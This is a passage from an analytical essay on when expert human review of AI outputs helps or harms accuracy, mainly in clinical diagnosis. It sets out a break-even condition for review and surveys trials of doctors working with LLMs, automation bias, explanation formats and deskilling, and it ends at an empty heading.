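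Planting errors avoids some of this difficulty, because the researchers know where the errors are. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. Expert reviewers can therefore miss more than half of the errors, though these figures don't show how laypeople would have done. At these rates, if ten ratings in every hundred were wrong, the experts would reject about 13 ratings, of which only about four would be wrong, and would miss nearly six errors.

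## When expert review improves results and when it worsens them

Expert review can make a system less accurate, because reviewers reject some right answers along with the wrong ones, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right without it.

### The break-even condition

Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, $d$ the share of its wrong answers that the expert corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the expert spoils. Accuracy after review is

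$$a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

Review helps if this is greater than $a$, which happens when the corrections, $(1-a)d$, outnumber the new mistakes, $af$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, and it climbs steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Take an expert who corrects half of a model's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, so that $d/f$ is 10:

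| Model's accuracy | Odds that it is right | Accuracy after review | Largest $f$ at which review does no harm (with $d = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.55% | 0.5% |

The same expert raises the weakest model's accuracy by six points and lowers the strongest model's by more than four. If the *EduPanel* experts had replaced every error they caught with a correct rating ($d = 0.44$, $f = 0.1$), their review would have left accuracy unchanged for a system that was right about 81% of the time.

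If the expert ignores the model and gives their own answer, which is right with probability $h$ whether or not the model is, then $d = h$ and $f = 1-h$, and the condition reduces to $h > a$. An expert who is less accurate than the model can still improve its results, but has to know which answers to leave alone.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they aren't. At 95% accuracy, the expert in the table still does more good than harm if the errors they remove are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as the ones they introduce.

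Average accuracy can also hide cases where review would help. Suppose that 90 of every 100 cases are routine and the model gets 99% of them right, while the other ten are unusual and it gets 59% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so reviewing every case lowers it to 92.75%. If the expert reviews only the ten unusual cases, accuracy rises to about 96.8%. This requires someone to recognise the unusual cases beforehand.

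Both $d$ and $f$ can change with the model, even when the expert stays the same. A better model's remaining errors are probably subtler and harder to catch, and an expert who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them. Rates measured with an old model are therefore a poor guide to how the same expert will perform with a new one.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

Medical informatics has a principle, sometimes called its fundamental theorem, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, points out that recent results contradict it. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment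 measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed.

The differences here are given as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate. When people were, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

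Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. The AI had the same accuracy in both, and the participants came from the same pool:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they wrongly changed none of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have wrongly changed at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the numbers, but they did not test this hypothesis.

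The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, such as classifying an image (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text, the combination of person and AI did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in expert review. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the systems can have resembled the LLMs of 2026.

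The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same research and found that the typical study consisted of a single session of about 30 trials. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (+0.12) and worse when they didn't (−0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

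The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31, and explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of about 0.30. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may have caused the difference. If feedback is the cause, the experiments underestimate experts who regularly learn how their decisions turned out. Many doctors don't learn this, for instance when a patient goes home from the emergency department and never returns.

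### Trials with doctors

The evidence on doctors working with LLMs is more recent and much thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies, found in a search up to June 2025. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Their combined estimate is that doctors with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the LLM helped or harmed accuracy.

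Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment found an average gain of 4.9 percentage points. The gain is statistically significant, but the predicted range for a new study runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. LLMs also improved the quality of clinical documents, although factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. In the studies that also tested the model alone, adding a doctor did not consistently improve the model's results. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite a second meta-analysis from 2026, which also found that LLMs help clinicians on average, but that the effects vary widely and there are signs of publication bias.

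*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the trial people most often cite against supervision. In late 2023, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, and half of them could use GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

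The doctors scored 16 points below the model's 92%, but the researchers didn't ask them to review the answers that earned that score. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced those answers, whereas the doctors wrote their own, so some of them may never have seen an answer that good. The gap therefore reflects both failure to get a good answer from the model and failure to accept one, and only the second is evidence about expert review.

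A later trial with the same cases and scoring removed much of the first problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions and told them to paste in the whole case. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, pasted their answers in with the case, and could then revise them. The model could also set out where it and the doctor agreed and criticise each diagnosis.

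| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the model's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups clearly did better with the model than without it. The model alone scored highest, but its lead over the assisted doctors was too small to be statistically reliable. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the doctors either worsened or improved the model's answers. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to the system's design. They report that only 8% of these doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may also have contributed.

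The model was in effect reviewing the doctors in the group that answered first. After they saw its analysis, their combined score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, so these doctors were much better at accepting good advice than the break-even condition requires.

But the model's second opinion wasn't fully independent. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's original diagnoses 48% of the time when it was shown them first, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. The same tendency to follow a user's suggestion lowered scores in the orthopaedic study, and it makes the model less useful when the doctor is wrong. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should get the model's answer before showing it the doctor's.

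### Emergency patients and rare diseases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, includes a test using real patient records from 76 randomly selected cases in a Boston hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's 2024 o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each suggested diagnoses from the information recorded at three stages. Two other attending physicians graded the suggestions and could hardly ever tell which ones came from a model.

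| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was right more often than the physicians at every stage, and its lead was largest when the least information was available. Its lead over the first physician fell from nine cases on arrival to two by admission. Two physicians are a small sample, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public, in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

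The study supports Rodman's claim about diagnosis from records, but it provides little evidence about review because the physicians didn't see o1's suggestions. For the break-even condition, it gives estimates of $a$ and of doctors' accuracy on their own, but not of $d$ or $f$. If the physicians had replaced all of o1's answers with their own, accuracy would have fallen. They might still have improved o1's results by changing only the answers they had good reason to doubt.

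The study also shows how quickly results for teams of doctors and AI go out of date. In earlier research on five cases about treatment decisions, the median score was 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors using it and 34% for doctors without it. The preview version of o1 scored 89% on the same cases.

An LLM may help beginners but not specialists. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience, to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. The doctors gave one diagnosis on their own, another after seeing ten suggestions from o1, and a third after reading its reasoning.

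Doctors who had recently finished their training improved significantly after seeing the model's suggestions, as did senior doctors from other specialties, but the two groups of blood specialists did not. After the doctors had seen the suggestions, there was no longer a detectable difference between the groups. Reading the model's reasoning as well brought no measurable further improvement. The specialists started with high scores and so had fewer errors to correct, though groups of seven are also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

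When the model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the odds that a doctor's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high as when it was included. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that bad output misleads doctors. The figure alone isn't enough to establish that, because it combines unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to help doctors find it. Trials in which researchers deliberately put errors in the advice, such as the two that Bihorac (2026) describes in *When you work with intelligent machines*, provide firmer evidence that bad advice lowers doctors' accuracy.

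The results for beginners make supervision harder to plan, because junior doctors gain more from the model's help than specialists do but are less able to correct it. If a hospital has junior doctors check the model's diagnoses, those diagnoses may in practice be used to correct the doctors' own.

### The argument that supervision will lower accuracy

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Once AI is reliably better at a task, they say, adding a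 doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites the 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. It also gives two reasons to expect review to worsen results. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, which the article says is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. In the break-even condition, algorithm aversion raises $f$ and deskilling lowers $d$, so both make review less worthwhile.

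The essay's best support is the arithmetic. If a model is 99% accurate and an expert corrects half of its errors, review lowers accuracy once the expert spoils more than about one right answer in 200. The essay's evidence about today's doctors is weaker. It contrasts GPT-4's score of 92% with the 76% scored by doctors who used it, figures reported in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). But that trial didn't test review, and the trial by Everett and colleagues found almost no gap. The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is fair, since newer models should do better, but the results for doctors working with GPT-4 are just as old.

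The authors draw a parallel with chess, where computers overtook the best players and, by 2017, the best teams of people and computers. Maloo's contrast with poker suggests that the parallel is weakest where important facts are missing from the record. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The break-even condition would predict this exception. Two of the authors have a commercial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

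The professional associations take the opposite position. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His question is about what patients want and doesn't show that the doctor improves the diagnosis.

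Whyte's objections to the evidence are more relevant. In IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* report, he notes that some of the cited studies were simulations and that some contradict the JAMA paper's conclusion. He also points to February 2026 research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. A model that correctly diagnoses a well-written case may do much worse when a worried patient has to supply the facts.

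*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that two doctors who worked on the 2023 trial of GPT-4, Andrew Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome. This is a reason to keep a doctor in charge of treatment, but it doesn't require the doctor to second-guess every diagnosis. For example, a doctor could accept the model's diagnosis and still decide with a frail patient that surgery isn't worth the risk.

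Robert Wachter, a doctor who has argued that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care, concedes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that AI will eventually turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the patient's problem, a task that many had expected to remain human. He still disagrees with the essay about how much of medicine consists of other things and how long patients will go on valuing them.

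### Using experts without giving them a veto

Most of this dispute is about giving the doctor the last word, but experts can also contribute before the model answers, or as one vote among several. According to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, models made better diagnoses when they first received lists of possible diagnoses from residents, who are doctors still training in their specialty. Pooled lists from several residents helped most. Residents also did better after seeing a strong model's list. The numbers of cases and residents were modest, and the effect varied between models and between individual pairings.

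This result can be consistent with the trial in which the model repeated the doctors' diagnoses, because a model that takes in a doctor's opinion will pick up good suggestions as well as bad ones. Pooling several opinions makes one person's mistake less likely to dominate.

The second arrangement combines independent answers by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI tended to make different errors. Berger and colleagues also describe such gains as well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgements.

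The arithmetic shows how less accurate experts can help. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, two doctors are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

$$0.75^2 + 0.85 \times 2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.88$$

so a majority vote beats the model by three points. If the doctors were right only 70% of the time, the vote would do no better than the model alone. The gain also shrinks if people and models make the same mistakes, as they often did in Arthur's study of everyday stories. Voting costs more than review as well, since two doctors must work through every case without seeing the model's answer.

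### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of these studies started from a written case, so someone had already done much of a doctor's work by talking to the patient, examining them and deciding what to record. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial took these steps for granted, and that the format may favour LLMs, which have trained on many such cases. Even the raw emergency records contained nurses' and doctors' observations, so the "AI alone" scores partly reflect the work of the people who wrote the records.

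A doctor at the bedside also has information that a text-only model lacks, such as how distressed the patient looks. This should raise $d$ in real care, because the doctor can correct errors that nobody could detect from the text. The two physicians in the emergency study had only the records, so they did not have this advantage. The essay in *JAMA* cites a comparison in which doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Those restrictions make the AI's lead look larger than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

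Other omissions favour the doctors. Those in the 2026 trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and had nothing else to do. Doctors in the outpatient clinics of large Chinese hospitals often see nearly 100 patients a day, according to Yu and colleagues, and a reviewer with that workload would probably catch fewer errors. Doctors are also not necessarily better than AI at gathering information. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged that Google's AMIE system drew out patients' complaints well 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. The February study of chatbots suggests that real patients may be harder to interview than simulated ones.

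Written cases also usually end with the answer, but in real care a doctor who is unsure can order a test, or ask the patient to come back if a fever hasn't gone in two days. This follow-up means that some early mistakes do little harm. In the emergency study, the first physician's accuracy rose from 55% on arrival to 79% on admission as more information came in. Follow-up can help an AI system in the same way if it receives the new results. In a 2023 randomised trial that the essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial involved real patients, but the task was narrow and had a numerical target.

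The missing evidence would come from trials in live care that compare doctors alone, AI alone and the two together, and that follow patients long enough to find out which was right. Rules on liability, regulation and payment make AI alone hard to test, as the *JAMA* paper acknowledges. Hospitals could still record the model's answer before the doctor sees it, along with the doctor's final decision and the eventual diagnosis. They could then estimate $a$, $d$ and $f$ for their own patients without leaving any patient's care to AI alone.

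## Why experts miss errors and what makes checking work

An expert may approve a model's wrong answer to a case they could have solved alone. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine. Recent experiments have mostly tested doctors, so their results apply to lawyers or engineers only by analogy.

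### How reliance builds up

Reviewers often see the model's answer before they have formed an opinion of their own. They then start from that answer and look for something wrong with it, which takes less thought than working out the answer themselves and brings fewer alternatives to mind.

Fluent wording also makes people more likely to accept a model's suggestion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis, and some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Right suggestions raised accuracy by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 with only a confidence figure. Wrong suggestions lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively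 Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they know, but less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence.

Accepting the model's advice also usually turns out well, so the reviewer has little reason to check the next answer. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and catches half of the errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer spends nearly seven hours checking for each error caught. At 99% accuracy, that rises to about 33 hours. Skimming is sensible for most answers, but a busy reviewer who starts to skim will miss the errors in the rest.

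How much effort a check takes depends on the kind of output. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference in effort is why AI helped in a Swedish screening trial but GPT-4 didn't help doctors in the 2023 trial, though neither trial tested the idea. In the Swedish trial, which included 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to verify.

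### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. An expert makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

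Sánchez considers an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of commission errors. It did not involve a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

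| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The figures are also a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic, because real screening systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient's care depended on these readings.

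These errors may not happen mainly because the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaces the model's opinion with a colleague's, but still shows it first, may have the same problem.

Omission errors appeared in an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to flag was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that readers took the absence of a flag as reassurance.

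Reviewers can miss what an LLM's output leaves out. A lawyer can check every sentence in a model's summary of a contract and still not notice that it omits a termination clause. The NASA expert who noticed that an accurate answer had omitted the main test of a microphone array already knew about the test. To find omissions, a reviewer has to go back to the source or have a list of what the answer should contain.

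Some failures are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians had no way to see this in their own patients, because it only showed up in a count across thousands.

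### Doctors trained to expect errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for commission errors with an LLM. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

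Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The difference is 11.6 points, or 14.0 after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The raw difference is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the group with altered recommendations scored about 23 points lower on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

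The training evidently didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial can't show whether it did because every participant had the training. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap could come partly from losing good advice. *Cognitive reshaping* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided baseline.

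Measuring how often a wrong suggestion misleads experts also requires a baseline, because they might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses in all of them but displayed its suggestions in only 140. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't.

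Most of the agreement with the wrong suggestions may therefore have been coincidence, much as people and models chose the same wrong explanations in Arthur's stories. The remaining gap of about 17 points was not statistically significant. Doctors with the assistant also did better overall: they included the right diagnosis among their three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it, after adjustment. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

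The signs of automation bias are weaker outside simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in which a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. It doesn't show how they would have handled a serious error, because the analysis covered their notes in general and not their responses to planted mistakes.

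Asking experts whether they rely too much on AI probably won't show whether they do, because people can only report the cases they noticed. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, trainees in general practice consistently said that the decision remained theirs. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three did recall a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a model.

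### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and the researchers concluded that expertise made them resilient. But the task was so hard that the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Following a wrong suggestion doesn't lower the accuracy of a doctor who would have been wrong anyway.

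The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, because the students relied on the AI more. But its measure of deference is flawed. It counts participants as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, even if they rejected the AI's suggestion and made a different mistake. Some of the apparent deference may therefore be lack of skill.

Better evidence that experts can resist bad advice comes from intensive care. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and a panel of five specialists had rated every option beforehand. The advice came from a prediction model, not an LLM, and was often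 poor:

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format led to significantly different results from having no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were usually better than more distant ones. The physicians still showed some automation bias. They chose the exact recommended treatment more often than they would have unaided, and the increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or poor.

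Sivaraman and colleagues think a clear recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, so this explanation is tentative. The kind of decision probably matters too. A physician can improve a treatment by moving one step away from the advice, whereas a wrong diagnosis usually has to be replaced.

### Explanations, lists and confidence cues

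Developers often try to help reviewers by having the model explain itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a second saw five ranked possibilities with short justifications, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. A control group had no AI advice.

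Showing radiologists the model's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model.

Their figures for wrong advice support a narrower conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the first item on a list of five possible diagnoses 80% of the time, the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time, and the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time. The list seems to have done harm, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. The step-by-step reasoning was no better than the plain diagnosis at helping radiologists reject an error.

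Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when judged by the first diagnosis on its list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, but that analysis left out many of the cases where advice could make a difference. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

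Xu and colleagues' results for physicians suggest the opposite. LLM explanations helped least of the four formats they tested, with a gain of 17.7 points. The gain was about eight points larger for a prediction with only a confidence figure, though that difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion. Together, the studies give no good reason to expect an explanation to expose a wrong answer, and some reason to avoid long lists of options.

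Another approach is to tell the reviewer how far to trust the advice. In a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, conducted with 72 physicians in 2026, cues about the model's accuracy and confidence led to a gain of 7.6 points. The usefulness of such cues depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the model is confident and wrong, the cue encourages the reviewer to trust an answer that needed checking.

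### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. Xu and colleagues call this order "Human-First" and recommend it for clinicians. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first.

The order made no difference to the final accuracy of either physicians or laypeople. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who decided first also scored no higher than those who saw the model's analysis first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions helped if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. This makes sense if the model is usually right, because people who see its suggestions early adopt its right answers as well as its errors.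 There is better evidence that deciding first protects against the model's mistakes than that it raises average accuracy.

A model is a less reliable check on a doctor's diagnosis if the doctor's answer goes into the prompt. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 published cases with notes from a simulated clinician, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they saw the case alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was unaffected.

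The notes also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at the same high setting. A doctor who reads a reply that repeats such a step may think the model has independently confirmed the plan.

Running the models many times helped here, because they often repeated a harmful step in some runs and left it out in others. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over the models, this reduced repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered lost accuracy in the three models the team tested this way.

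### Loss of skill

Checking works only while the reviewer can still do the task. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, looking only at procedures done with the software off. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so AI is only one possible cause.

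Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used such software, while they used it and after they gave it up. They recorded how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
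| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The odds ratio for finding a polyp afterwards, compared with before, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors. The Polish estimate was 0.69, below both intervals, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely.

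Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and may have become less watchful whenever it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so their old habits had time to return. But the Norwegian study did not count the smallest polyps, which account for much of the software's benefit, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors with that little experience would normally improve over the about 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide some harm caused by the software.

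Neither study involved a language model. Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of how clinicians perform unaided after using AI. The evidence on trainees who work with LLMs is mostly about immediate results. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured help from an LLM can improve a trainee's diagnoses at the time, but that its convenience may lead trainees to generate fewer ideas of their own. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is limited.

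### How review can wear away expertise

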